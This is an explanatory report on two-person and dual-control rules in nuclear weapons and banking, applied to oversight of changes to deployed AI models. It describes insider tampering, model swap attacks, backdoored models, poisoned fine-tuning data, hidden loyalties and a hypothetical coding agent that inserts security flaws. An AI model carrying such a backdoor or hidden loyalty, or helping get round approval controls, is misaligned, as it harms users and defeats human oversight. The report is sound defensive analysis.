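# Two-person rules from nuclear weapons and banking, applied to changes in AI models

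## What a two-person rule is and what counts as a model change

A two-person rule allows an action only when two authorized people take part in it. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys, banks to vaults and large payments, and software companies to changes in the code that runs their services. They do so for much the same reason. One person acting alone could do great harm, and the organization would rather accept some delay and expense than rely on that person.

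Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history from Sandia National Laboratories, traces the two-person rule back to businesses that guarded valuables, although people often date it to the Cold War. In 1855 a British railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and arranged the keys so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves with accomplices inside the company copied both keys and took the gold.

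Developers of AI models now face a similar problem, because an employee with the right access can change how a model behaves for everyone who uses it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which proposes what developers should disclose about the models they run in-house, lists malicious modification by employees or contractors as an insider risk, alongside theft and catastrophic misuse. An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, or whose account somebody else is using. The proposal adds that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

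### Error, malice and stolen accounts

One person can cause harm by mistake, on purpose, or by losing control of an account to someone else. Organizations expect a second person to stop all three, but the second person has a different job in each case.

If an engineer accidentally deletes a line from a configuration file, the reviewer only needs to know the system well and pay attention, because the engineer wants the same outcome and will gladly explain the change. An engineer who wants to do damage knows what the reviewer usually checks, can design the change to pass, and can offer a plausible reason for it, so the reviewer needs some suspicion and the freedom to refuse. If an outsider has stolen the engineer's password, the engineer may know nothing about the request, and the most useful thing the reviewer can do is phone the engineer and ask whether it is genuine. Phoning would not help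 against a dishonest engineer, who would say yes.

Google calls the rule "multi-party authorization" in its guidance for engineers and expects it to give some protection against mistakes, sabotage by employees and outside attackers. Review catches mistakes, and employees who consider sabotage risk discipline. An outside attacker has to compromise a second person or build a change that gets through review. The protection against stolen accounts is weaker when everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed computer, because an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. Ross Anderson (2020) describes the same weakness in company accounts departments in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. He notes that taking over two clerks' computers is easier than corrupting two clerks. For very risky operations, Google suggests a further confirmation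 on the requester's phone, which helps against a widespread break-in but not against a dishonest requester, who can simply confirm.

One person may also control two accounts, so a computer check for two different account names does not establish that two people were involved. SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, gives the example of an attacker who proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. Someone who controls an automated "robot" account with permission to review code can use it for the same purpose.

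The glossary entry *two-person control*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires at least two authorized people to keep the material under continuous surveillance, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. NIST's *dual authorization* likewise requires the "presence and actions" of two such people for access to restricted resources. A colleague who approves a change without being able to tell a good one from a bad one doesn't meet either definition. This matters a good deal for AI models because nobody can read some parts of them.

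### Acting together and acting in turn

Two-person rules come in two main forms. In one, both people act at the same time, as when two officers turn separate launch keys or two bank employees open a vault that needs both their combinations. Banks call this dual control. The military has a related but stricter arrangement called two-person integrity, under which nobody is ever alone with the weapon or the cryptographic key, even when nobody is using it.

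In the other form, the two people act in sequence. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), an article for Citigroup's business customers, describes this for payments. A "maker" creates the request, and a "checker" examines and approves it. Banks call the arrangement maker-checker. Software teams do something similar when one engineer writes a change and another reads it before it goes live, though "requester" and "approver" are the natural words there.

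The maker-checker sequence gives the approver a record to study, even in another building or on another day. But because time passes between the steps, a computer system has to keep track of requests that one person has approved and another has not, a complication Anderson points out for banking software. The system must also make sure that nobody alters a request between the approval and the act. Two people turning keys side by side face less risk of such alteration, but they have little to examine. Changes to AI models nearly always follow the maker-checker pattern, so both the record and the delay matter for them.

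Organizations use threshold approval, also written *m*-of-*n*, because few can name just two people and wait for both. Under this rule, any *m* of *n* named people can authorize an act together. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry on separation of duty, describes the simplest case, in which any authorized user may begin the operation and any other authorized user may complete it. With five authorized people and a threshold of two, ten different pairs could approve a change. This lets work continue through holidays and illness, but any of those pairs could also misuse the power.

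Pedersen also distinguishes between engineered and procedural rules, a distinction that applies to all these forms. An engineered rule rests on a technical barrier, such as a safe that will not open without both combinations, while a procedural rule depends on people following it. A company that tells its staff to get a colleague's approval before editing a model's instructions has a procedural rule. If the deployment system blocks any edit without that approval, the rule is engineered, at least for people who cannot reconfigure the system.

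### Separation of duties

Dividing a process into different jobs differs from both forms. Anderson explains the difference with corporate purchasing. A manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk raises the order, and a store clerk records the delivery. An accounts clerk then matches the invoice against the order and the delivery record before an accounts manager signs the cheque. Each person does a different piece of work rather than repeating a colleague's decision, and a fraud shows up because their records don't match.

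Anderson's civilian example of dual control is a letter of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover a loan made by another. A crook who corruptly obtains such a letter has time to plunder the loan, because the guaranteeing bank learns of trouble only when the borrower defaults. Banks therefore don't want any manager to be able to issue one alone. He reasons that, in general, slow detection and difficult recovery justify extra effort on prevention, perhaps through dual control. Cashiers can easily take cash, but banks deal with that by counting it every day.

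"Separation of duty" has a broad and a narrow sense. Anderson uses it broadly, to cover both dual control and "functional separation", and NIST's glossary likewise treats the two-person rule as one kind of separation of duty. The narrow sense, Anderson's functional separation, is more useful for discussing AI models, because a developer can have dual control without functional separation, or the reverse. One team might prepare training data, another train the model and another test it, while a single engineer can put any file into service. Or two engineers on one team might carefully approve each other's changes while sharing the same access, knowledge and blind spots. Anderson thinks functional separation is often the more important control, because it divides know-how as well as access, though he concedes that some people in any organization have to understand the whole system.

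### The parts of a deployed model

The "model" that the public uses consists of several parts, and anyone who can change even one of them can change its answers.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets. They determine how the model turns the text it is given into a score for each possible next word or piece of a word. Engineers can copy, measure and test the weights, but cannot read them as they would read a program. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

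The system prompt is text that the operator places before anything the user writes. It might specify what product the model is part of, which subjects to avoid and what tone to take. Changing the system prompt changes the text the model responds to but not its weights.

Safety filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check what users send or what the model produces and block some of it. If someone switches off a filter, the model can start giving out dangerous instructions even though its weights and prompt haven't changed.

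Serving settings determine which saved model receives a request, which tools it can use, how long it may run, and how randomly it chooses words. The usual control for randomness is the temperature *T*. The system divides each candidate word's score by *T* and makes the word's probability proportional to the exponential of the result. If two words have scores that differ by 2, changing one number in a settings file to lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the odds in favor of the higher-scoring word from about 7:1 to about 55:1.

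### Prompt edits, fine-tune merges and checkpoint swaps

A system prompt edit changes the model's standing instructions. It needs no training and can take effect with the next conversation. An approver can read all of it, which is a considerable advantage, but reading it isn't enough to know how the model will respond across millions of conversations.

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's behavior by training it further, usually on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. A fine-tune merge accepts the result into the production model, the one that serves users. "Merge" has several meanings in this work, so anyone asked to approve a merge should find out which one the requester means.

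A model change can also be the merging of an add-on into the model's weights. A common type of add-on, the low-rank adapter, leaves a matrix of weights *W* unchanged and supplies two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is a correction to it. Merging the adapter means calculating *W* + *BA* and saving the result as the new weights. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 contains about 131,000, less than 1% as many. But the product *BA* is as large as *W*, and adding it can change all 16.8 million numbers, so the adapter's file size is a poor guide to the size of the change.

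Merging can also mean combining the weights of two models, for instance by taking a weighted average, λ*W*₁ + (1 − λ)*W*₂, where λ sets the share of each. Software engineers use "merging a change" to mean accepting it into the production branch, the official version of the files from which the company runs its service. This is a decision and involves no arithmetic on the weights. The same piece of work may involve both the arithmetic and the decision. For example, an engineer might merge an adapter into a model's weights and then ask a colleague to merge the new file into the production branch.

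A checkpoint swap replaces the weights that serve users with another saved set. Developers do this whenever they release a new version or go back to an old one. The edit may be as small as a new file name in the serving settings, but it replaces the entire model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call the malicious version a "model swap attack", in which someone trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one. They recommend signing checkpoints and comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file that change if any part of the file does. A matching hash shows that the file in service is the one the company approved, but not that the company was right to approve it.

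### Why a small change can matter

A bank clerk who mistypes a payment usually harms one customer, but an edit to a production model can reach every user of that model at once. Developers can limit the harm by releasing a change to a small share of their machines first, a practice that Google recommends for configuration files, with automatic health checks along the way. These checks are good at detecting a crashed service, but they are much less likely to detect a model that has started giving slightly worse advice on a single subject.

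Users may not notice a change either, because the product keeps its name, many operators keep their prompts private, and answers already vary between conversations due to randomness in choosing words. Some changes are obvious, as when xAI's chatbot Grok began producing conspicuously odd answers in 2025 after an edit to its prompt. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to find crude tampering with weights fairly easily. Adding random noise, for example, makes the model's measured errors jump compared with its saved checkpoints. They also think evaluators can uncover a consistent political bias by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until a particular phrase or setting triggers it, so the model can pass its tests and misbehave later. A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, could be harder still to find.

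Their report opens with a hypothetical case set in 2028. Foreign operatives corrupt a widely used coding agent so that it inserts subtle security flaws when it detects signs of American software, and the company doesn't find out for nine months. The case illustrates how much harm is possible, but a two-person rule at release probably wouldn't have prevented it. The operatives steal engineers' credentials to learn how the company filters its data, then plant poisoned data in public code that the company collects. An honest approver at release would have seen a model that passed its tests. A second person has a better chance of catching tampering in private fine-tuning data, which an attacker generally needs inside access to corrupt. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than data from the public internet.

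Banks have another advantage over model developers. Their ledgers must add up to zero, so a programmer who adds money to an account has to take it from somewhere, and according to Anderson the balancing checks raise the alarm within a day or two. A model's weights have no such total to check. Once somebody finds the problem, the developer can restore the old checkpoint in minutes, but that does not undo the code the altered model wrote or the decisions people made on its advice.

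## How two-person control of nuclear weapons works

People use "the two-man rule" for several arrangements that protect American nuclear weapons. The best known requires two keys to launch a missile. Another forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, even to change a part. A third uses coded locks, so that a crew cannot use a locked weapon until a distant headquarters sends the code. These arrangements appeared at different times and guard against different people, so accounts of when "the rule" began differ.

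### From civilian custody to coded locks

The United States at first kept its atomic bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, while the Air Force held the aircraft that would drop them. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans et al., 1975), a history requested by the Secretary of Defense, found that officials defended civilian custody rigidly in the early years, then relaxed it surprisingly quickly because the armed forces wanted weapons close at hand and the Soviet threat was growing.

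By the end of the 1950s many weapons stood on alert, and the newer ones had their nuclear cores sealed inside, so nobody had to fetch and insert a core before use. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND Corporation research memorandum, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' electrical equipment, also treated deliberate unauthorized use as a danger, alongside equipment failures and accidents, in an October 1961 report since released by the National Security Archive.

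Weapons on allied bases caused particular alarm. American troops had custody of them, but allied pilots flew some of the aircraft that carried them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, opens with an account of inspectors who visited Germany and Turkey. They found an aircraft on the runway with working nuclear weapons aboard, a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and one 18-year-old American sentry nearby with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

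President Kennedy took up the problem soon after he entered office. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, a catalog of his national security orders, includes one from April 6, 1961 on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. That October, Kennedy received a memorandum, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, with the preliminary conclusions of a task force under General Partridge. The task force judged the existing safeguards against accidental detonation and unfriendly seizure adequate.

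On June 6, 1962, Kennedy nonetheless issued National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, which committed the government to buy locking devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those for American units. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options eight days earlier. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost $23.4 million and which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964.

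These locks became known as permissive action links, or PALs. Wiesner listed four aims for them, in increasing order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop a single "psychotic" individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

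He did not expect the available hardware to fully achieve the last aim. The main device was an electromechanical lock that kept a bomb or warhead inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs would temporarily get a plain combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

With a PAL, the second person is whoever holds the number that unlocks the weapon. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it. A headquarters could keep the number in normal times and release it to the American officer on the spot if necessary. Control would then be exactly where it was before the locks were installed.

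Writers disagree about what worried Kennedy most. According to Anderson, officials presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, although a deranged officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, argues that the original concern was host countries and bases that Warsaw Pact forces might overrun. Wiesner's memorandum partly supports Bellovin's view, because Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt with the first item on his list, at least in part, and the order did not cover missiles in the United States. Kennedy's decision to lock the weapons of American units fits either explanation, since an invader could capture those too. The dates on the documents rule out Anderson's claim that Wiesner's inquiry followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet submarine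 B-59 came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

Many generals disliked the locks. Bellovin reports that senior officers considered Kennedy young and inexperienced and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. They also feared that a lock might fail in wartime. But they liked that the locks let them spread weapons across Europe without losing control of them. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program ahead of almost everything else, but in 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, still found battlefield weapons without PALs. In 1981 about half the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

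The Navy did without PALs on its submarines for much longer. According to a 1987 study cited by Pedersen, the chance of an accidental launch was minimal because so many of the crew had to take part. The whole crew heard an announcement that launch orders had arrived, and two teams of officers that did not include the captain verified them. Crew members with no role in the launch sequence held the launch keys until the orders were verified.

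### When the two-person rule began

Accounts that date the two-man rule to 1962 probably refer to NSAM 160, Kennedy's order, and Pedersen found no earlier document on nuclear weapons. But as released, neither the order nor Wiesner's memorandum calls for two people. A single American officer could hold the number and unlock the weapon. Wiesner also remarked that the danger from one disturbed individual had already received attention, which suggests that some such rule was in force by May 1962.

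*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former Sandia engineer, describes the War-Peace Switch, a 1959 example that went into the cockpits of Strategic Air Command aircraft. The Command ran the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers and missiles. Sandia's engineers proposed wiring the switch in series with the existing bomb control box, so that both were needed to release a bomb, and placing it away from the box, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intent. They were mainly trying to prevent an accidental release, a greater worry now that loaded bombers stood on ground alert.

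Pedersen also cites a study that traces the idea of PALs to 1958 and describes early versions with two separate combinations. On June 10, 1960, the Defense Department issued a directive that required "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders, but did not specify those measures. In the department's much later announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, officials said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

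Two-person measures for nuclear weapons go back at least to the late 1950s, and 1962 is better described as the year Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons in Europe. There may be no founding order, since Pedersen concluded that the safeguards do not stem from any one identifiable procedure.

### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The Air Force has kept Minuteman missiles in silos across the northern United States since the 1960s. Two officers carry out a launch from an underground launch control center, usually some distance from the missiles.

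1. **The order arrives.** The crew receives an encrypted radio message, known as an Emergency Action Message, which authorizes a launch and identifies the targets. The president can give the order without anyone else's consent.
2. **Both officers authenticate it.** They open a safe with two locks, which neither can open alone, and take out a sealed authenticator, an envelope with a code inside. Each officer compares this code with the one in the message, and both must agree that the order is valid.
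3. **They unlock the missiles.** The crew enters a further code at a panel in the launch center. This is the code at the center of the dispute over the zeros, described below.
4. **They turn their keys together.** The keys are several meters apart, and the officers have to turn them within a few seconds of each other, so one person cannot simply run between them.
5. **Another launch center does the same.** The missiles launch only after a crew elsewhere has also carried out the procedure.

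The last step protects against two officers who agree to launch without an order, because they would still need help from a second crew elsewhere. It protects less against a convincing false order, which could deceive both crews.

Anderson describes an American rule that a warhead may detonate only with authorization, the right environment, and intent. The president supplies authorization. Sensors check the environment, for example by detecting the acceleration and free fall of a missile's flight. The two officers' keys establish intent, meaning that the people in charge of the weapon have unmistakably commanded its use. The second officer can therefore stop a colleague who has no order, but the officers aren't expected to judge whether a valid order is a good idea.

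The Titan II, an older missile, depended more heavily on its crew. The computer scientist Matt Blaze visited a preserved launch site in Arizona in 2009 and talked to former crew members. His *Notes from the No Lone Zone* describes a safe that held the launch keys and codes and had two padlocks, one belonging to each launch officer. In the early 1970s the Air Force added a coded valve to the missile's fuel lines, but the crew kept its code in the same safe. The two officers had everything they needed to launch the missile, and as far as Blaze could tell, no other site had to agree.

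### Could one person defeat the two keys?

The journalist Ron Rosenbaum published claims in 1978 that one missile officer could operate both keys, and the story has circulated ever since. Bellovin goes further, saying that from what he has read, every launch officer independently worked out a way to do it with simple objects. He offers no test or official record, and the claim that *every* officer did so sounds like an exaggeration, but the basic idea is plausible. The keys are too far apart for one person to reach both by hand, but an officer with time to prepare might rig up a way to turn them.

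Blaze reached a similar view from looking at the equipment. Ordinary screws appeared to hold the maintenance panels on the Titan II consoles, and he thought one person alone in the control center could easily bypass the keys electrically. He called the security of the two-key ritual perhaps "largely symbolic". The type of safe used is rated for only five minutes against forced entry, and the padlocks were ordinary commercial ones.

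The two-person rule is still useful, but it depends heavily on the other officer being in the room. That officer would notice someone taking a console apart or attaching something to a key, and could intervene. Blaze thought the designers meant the equipment to deter one person from misbehaving in front of others, not to withstand a determined attack. On this view, the rule that nobody could be alone there mattered more than the equipment.

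It also meant the system depended on the other officer's willingness to object. Titan crews trained, worked and took time off together for months or years. Blaze contrasts this with organizations that rotate staff so that employees can't predict who their partner will be. He assumes the Air Force accepted the risk because launching a missile required a team that worked well together.

### The dispute over the all-zero codes

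Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe, and coded locks for missiles in the United States came later. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missile locks block launch and do not have to be inside the warhead, so specialists often call them use-control systems and reserve "PAL" for locks on the weapon itself. Bellovin explains that the locks on domestic missiles were meant to guard against the launch officers. A crew would need a number from higher command as well as its own keys.

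*How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early to mid-1970s and later a prominent critic of nuclear command procedures, as saying that the locks had offered no such protection. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to all zeros, and everyone knew it. He said the launch checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed any other digit. Blair believed that the command feared unauthorized launches much less than it feared a lock delaying a real order. When he told Robert McNamara, who had been Secretary of Defense when the locks were installed, McNamara demanded to know who had authorized the all-zero setting.

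Blair said the practice ended in 1977. Bellovin credits Blair with ending it by telling Congress, after which the Air Force introduced real codes.

The Air Force has disputed the story, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile and naming Blair as the source of the claim. Some of Blair's defenders reply that both statements could be true. They say Blair was describing the setting on the panel, and if "enable" means preparing a missile for an actual wartime launch, no crew ever used any code for that. This reading is possible, but the Air Force's wording looks like a flat denial.

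Blair's account deserves considerable weight because he did the job and described a specific checklist item. But it is one man's recollection, and the checklists themselves would be much better evidence. The dates support his account slightly. Strategic missiles had use-control systems by 1976 or 1977, which is consistent with Blair's date for the change, but also with working locks first being installed then.

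If Blair was right, the zeros removed headquarters from the process but left the two-person rule in place. Both officers still had to turn their keys, and a crew at another launch center still had to act. However, two crews who conspired would no longer have needed anything from outside. The people running the missiles had left the lock installed while weakening a control that they considered a threat to their mission.

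### No-lone zones and the Two-Person Concept

The Air Force applies its two-person rule to much more than launches. Most of the work on nuclear weapons is storage, transport and maintenance, and a technician alone with a warhead could damage or alter it without anyone noticing for a long time. The current rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction that the service amended in 2022. The instruction applies this "Two-Person Concept" to weapons, weapon systems and certain critical components.

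A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with any of these. Commanders mark the zones at entry points inside a building but not outside, where signs would show an intruder where to go. Blaze found that the no-lone zones at the old Titan sites covered everything except the kitchen, the sleeping quarters and the toilet.

Two people are not enough unless they are the right two. Their commander must authorize them, and a supervisor must verify that each of them

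- holds a current reliability certification,
- knows the safety and security requirements of the task,
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure,
- has completed the training, and
- has an assignment to perform that task.

The most important requirement is the ability to detect a mistake, which is also part of NIST's definition of two-person control. Pedersen found that a 1979 Navy report mentioned only a two-man rule for access to nuclear material, but that under later Air Force instructions each person was expected to recognize a wrong act by the other. Team members must also stop any such act immediately and report it.

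If one person in a no-lone zone has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, everyone who knows of it must report a violation, even if the weapon is untouched. A brief lapse isn't a violation if nobody could have tampered with the weapon during it. For example, a member of a larger team may go to a lavatory inside the zone, as long as the lavatory gives no access to the weapon. Partners may also lose sight of each other briefly if the task makes constant observation unsafe or impossible.

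Crews may break the two-person rule in an emergency that puts people or weapons in immediate danger, but they have to report it afterwards. The Air Force specifically excludes war exercises from this exception so that commanders can't use the pressure of a drill as a reason to send someone in alone.

The rules limit who can make up a team. The guard who controls entry to a zone can't count as the partner of someone inside, and two people with only interim certification can't form a team. A visitor without the right qualifications needs an escort of two. "Sigma 14" access covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards. The Air Force bars anyone who has it from teams that may have access to a weapon, which keeps people who know the weaknesses from getting a chance to exploit them.

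The stated aim of two-person control has become slightly more modest. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes a 2013 instruction meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect act, while the current instruction aims to minimize and detect opportunities for such an act. The newer aim is more realistic, and it explains the other precautions around the teams. Where crews use wire seals, a broken seal or a mismatched serial number shows that someone may have been inside. Vaults for critical components can have two padlocks, with no person able to open both, and motion detectors that report to a staffed room elsewhere.

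### Choosing reliable people

A second person adds little protection if both people are unstable or easy to bribe. The Personnel Reliability Program, which the Air Force now calls the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, screens people who work with nuclear weapons and must certify them before they can join a two-person team. Pedersen describes the standards for the military's chemical weapons program, which required candidates to be emotionally and mentally stable, trustworthy, physically competent and adequately trained. A 1987 report said the two programs had the same requirements. Stevens traces the formal concept of personnel reliability partly to Iklé's work in 1958, so screening people and locking weapons have some of the same origins.

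Screening reduces the chance that any one person is dangerous, and pairing limits what a dangerous person can do alone if screening fails, as it sometimes does. Pedersen gives the example of Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher who passed a reliability program for work with dangerous germs. The FBI later suspected him of the 2001 anthrax mailings, which killed five people.

### Split codes and cryptographic keys

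Two people can also split a secret so that neither knows all of it. Pedersen cites a 1973 Sandia report on how crews changed the codes in PALs. One man set half of the new code and another set the other half. With some five-number combination locks, one man knew the beginning, the other knew the end, and both saw the middle number.

If each of the five numbers is a single digit, there are 100,000 possible codes, but each man knows three digits and has only 100 possibilities left to try. Splitting a short code this way therefore gives poor protection against either of the two people who share it, unless the lock limits the number of attempts. Later PALs limited attempts and used longer codes. With a 12-digit code split in half, each person would still have a million possibilities to try. Mathematicians have since devised ways to split a secret so that one person's share reveals nothing about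 the whole.

When a maintenance team works at a Minuteman launch center after its critical components have been removed, two combination locks can secure the entrance. Department of the Air Force rules forbid any one person from ever knowing both combinations.

Cryptographic keys, the secret settings that let military units encode and decode messages, need the same kind of protection for a slightly different reason. The theft of a key can go unnoticed, unlike that of a warhead, because a spy can copy a list of keys and put it back. The military therefore protects its most sensitive keys with two-person integrity, which means that keys not in use stay behind two locks, and no one person can open both. For nuclear codes, the protection can extend to the equipment that handles them. If a live launch code passes through a piece of equipment and cannot be overwritten, the Air Force has to keep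 that equipment under two-person control or in approved storage, in some cases until every code inside it has gone out of use.

The US Navy already had a two-man rule for nuclear material in 1979, so the general idea did not originate with the John Walker case, which is often linked to two-person integrity. Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985. He had been able to copy keys while alone with them, which would have been much harder with a second person in the room. His case may have led the military to extend the rule to keys or enforce it more strictly, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

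## How dual control works in banks and payment systems

Banks handle so many transactions that they couldn't afford to assign two people to each one, as the Air Force does with every warhead. They rely mostly on dividing ordinary work among employees, and reserve strict dual control for vaults, large payments and a few high-risk items such as blank checks.

### Two books and two clerks

The oldest of these arrangements is double-entry bookkeeping, which merchants in Cairo used in the twelfth century. Anderson explains in *Banking and Bookkeeping* that it helped businesses grow beyond what one family could run, because owners who hired outside managers needed a way to limit fraud. A firm records every transaction twice, as a credit in one book and a debit in another. If it sells $100 worth of goods on credit, it credits Sales and debits Receivables, the account for money that customers owe.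 When the customer pays, it credits Receivables and debits Cash. If debits count as positive and credits as negative, all the entries add up to zero.

In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the cash and receivables records. Suppose the cash clerk pocketed the customer's $100 and recorded nothing. The receivables clerk would still see an unpaid debt, and the firm would eventually chase a customer who had a receipt. To hide the theft, the cash clerk would need the receivables clerk to cancel the debt.

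Bank branches did much the same with banknotes. Each cashier balanced the cash tray against the ledger before locking it in the vault for the night. Inspectors could also arrive without notice and require all the books to balance before anyone went home, so a cashier who had taken money from the tray couldn't count on having until the annual audit to replace it.

Computers can weaken this protection without anyone noticing. If all the ledgers are views of a single database, a technician with an editing tool may be able to change both sides of an entry, even if the screens appear to keep them separate. Staff also find gaps in what the system records. At one bank that didn't audit changes of address, a cashier discovered he could change a customer's address, issue an extra card and then change the address back.

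### Joint custody and double signatures

Bookkeeping can reveal a loss but not prevent it, so banks also keep valuables under joint custody. *Asset Management Operations and Controls*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, treats joint custody and dual control as the same thing. At least two authorized people must handle the asset and carry out any transaction that moves it. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), guidance from an international body of bank supervisors, defines dual control more loosely, as two or more separate "entities (usually persons)" acting together to protect a sensitive function or information. That wording would allow one of the entities to be a machine.

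American law requires national banks to keep the assets they hold as a fiduciary (on behalf of someone else, as in a trust) under the joint control of at least two officers or employees designated by the board of directors. When a client brings in share certificates, for example, two employees typically receive them, write a record, and keep joint custody of them until the operations department takes over. The certificates then go to another approved custodian or into a vault that nobody can open alone. Two employees must be present from the start because one person acting alone could most easily steal the certificates before any record of them exists.

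The OCC extends joint custody to unissued checks, check-signing machines and the devices that banks use to guarantee signatures. These are worth little, but a thief could use them to make valuable documents that look genuine. Anderson writes that well-run banks present such controls to their staff as protection against blackmail and kidnapping, since a gang has less reason to seize a manager who can't open the vault alone.

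Double signatures apply the same idea to documents. The Basel Committee's core principles for supervisors, published by the BIS (Bank for International Settlements), group them with dual control of assets and cross-checking under the "four-eyes principle". According to Anderson, two managers sign almost everything in Swiss banks, while American banks are more relaxed. He adds that dual control becomes fragile where one organization has to rely on another. When banks in California installed new check-processing equipment, they began to ignore customers' instructions that checks needed two signatures. A thief could then get paid with one signature, even though the customers still had two people signing.

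### One payment from entry to reconciliation

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to wire $250,000 to a supplier. Most of the controls below appear in *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many American banks. The dollar limits are invented, since each bank sets its own.

Before anyone can enter a payment, an administrator sets up staff accounts and decides what each one can do. The FDIC expects different people to grant access, enter payments and approve them. Administrators shouldn't be able to make payments, and nobody who sends wires should have more than one set of credentials. A dishonest employee acting alone therefore starts with at most one of these three powers, and an outsider has to steal an account to get any.

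The maker then enters the supplier's name, account number and amount. The software checks the request against the maker's limits, and may also restrict the time of day and the destination country, or require extra steps for a new payee. If this maker can enter up to $300,000 a day, the payment goes to the next stage. A thief using the maker's account would have to stay within the same limits. A limit on each payment is not enough, because someone could split $250,000 into 26 payments of less than $10,000. A limit on the daily total prevents this, but only within a single day.

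Bigger payments usually need a more senior checker. The bank might let any colleague approve up to $100,000 and require a manager's approval for anything larger. The software puts the $250,000 order on hold and sends it to the managers who can release it. Kayhan recommends naming at least three approvers, in case some are busy or away. To get the order released, the thief has to deceive a manager, take over a manager's account, or interfere with the software that holds the order.

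If the maker has typed a false account number onto both the request form and the screen, the manager won't catch it by comparing the two. The manager needs information that didn't pass through the maker, such as the customer's original instruction or the account details from an earlier payment. The FDIC lists callbacks, in which the bank phones the customer to confirm the payment, among the controls on funds transfers. The bank has to use a number already on file, because a thief who sent the request could have included a false phone number. To get past a proper callback, the thief would have to change the stored number beforehand, intercept the call, or have an accomplice at the customer's office.

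It also matters who places the call. Anderson describes how Feezan Hameed stole at least £113 million from business customers of Lloyds Bank between 2013 and 2015. Two corrupt employees picked out companies with plenty of money. Hameed phoned each company, claimed to be from the bank, and read out a couple of recent transactions as proof. He then asked for a code from the company's security device. He had already logged in as the customer and prepared a batch of payments, which the code released. The victims had approved payments they had never seen, so the second approver needs to see the payee and the amount.

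Once satisfied, the manager releases the payment. The software should send exactly the order that the manager saw, and any later edit should cancel the approval. Otherwise a thief could get approval for a genuine payment and then change the account number. Templates for regular payments need the same care, because one altered template could redirect every later payment while each one looked routine. Someone who maintains the payment software could also try to add an extra order to the queue after the approval stage. If the bank uses Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, the transfer is immediate and the bank has no right to reverse it.

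The next day, somebody who neither entered nor approved the payment compares the bank's ledger with a statement from the Federal Reserve. The FDIC wants the statement's figures to come from a different system than the ledger's, because software that concealed a theft could also produce a false report of it. This comparison should catch an order that someone inserted into the queue, since the statement would show a payment missing from the ledger. To hide it, the thief would have to falsify either the Federal Reserve's record, which the bank doesn't control, or the copy that bank staff read, and some thieves have attacked payment screens and printouts for that reason. But the comparison won't catch a fraudulent payment that the maker entered and the manager approved, because the two records agree. The manufacturer is more likely to notice, when the supplier complains that it wasn't paid.

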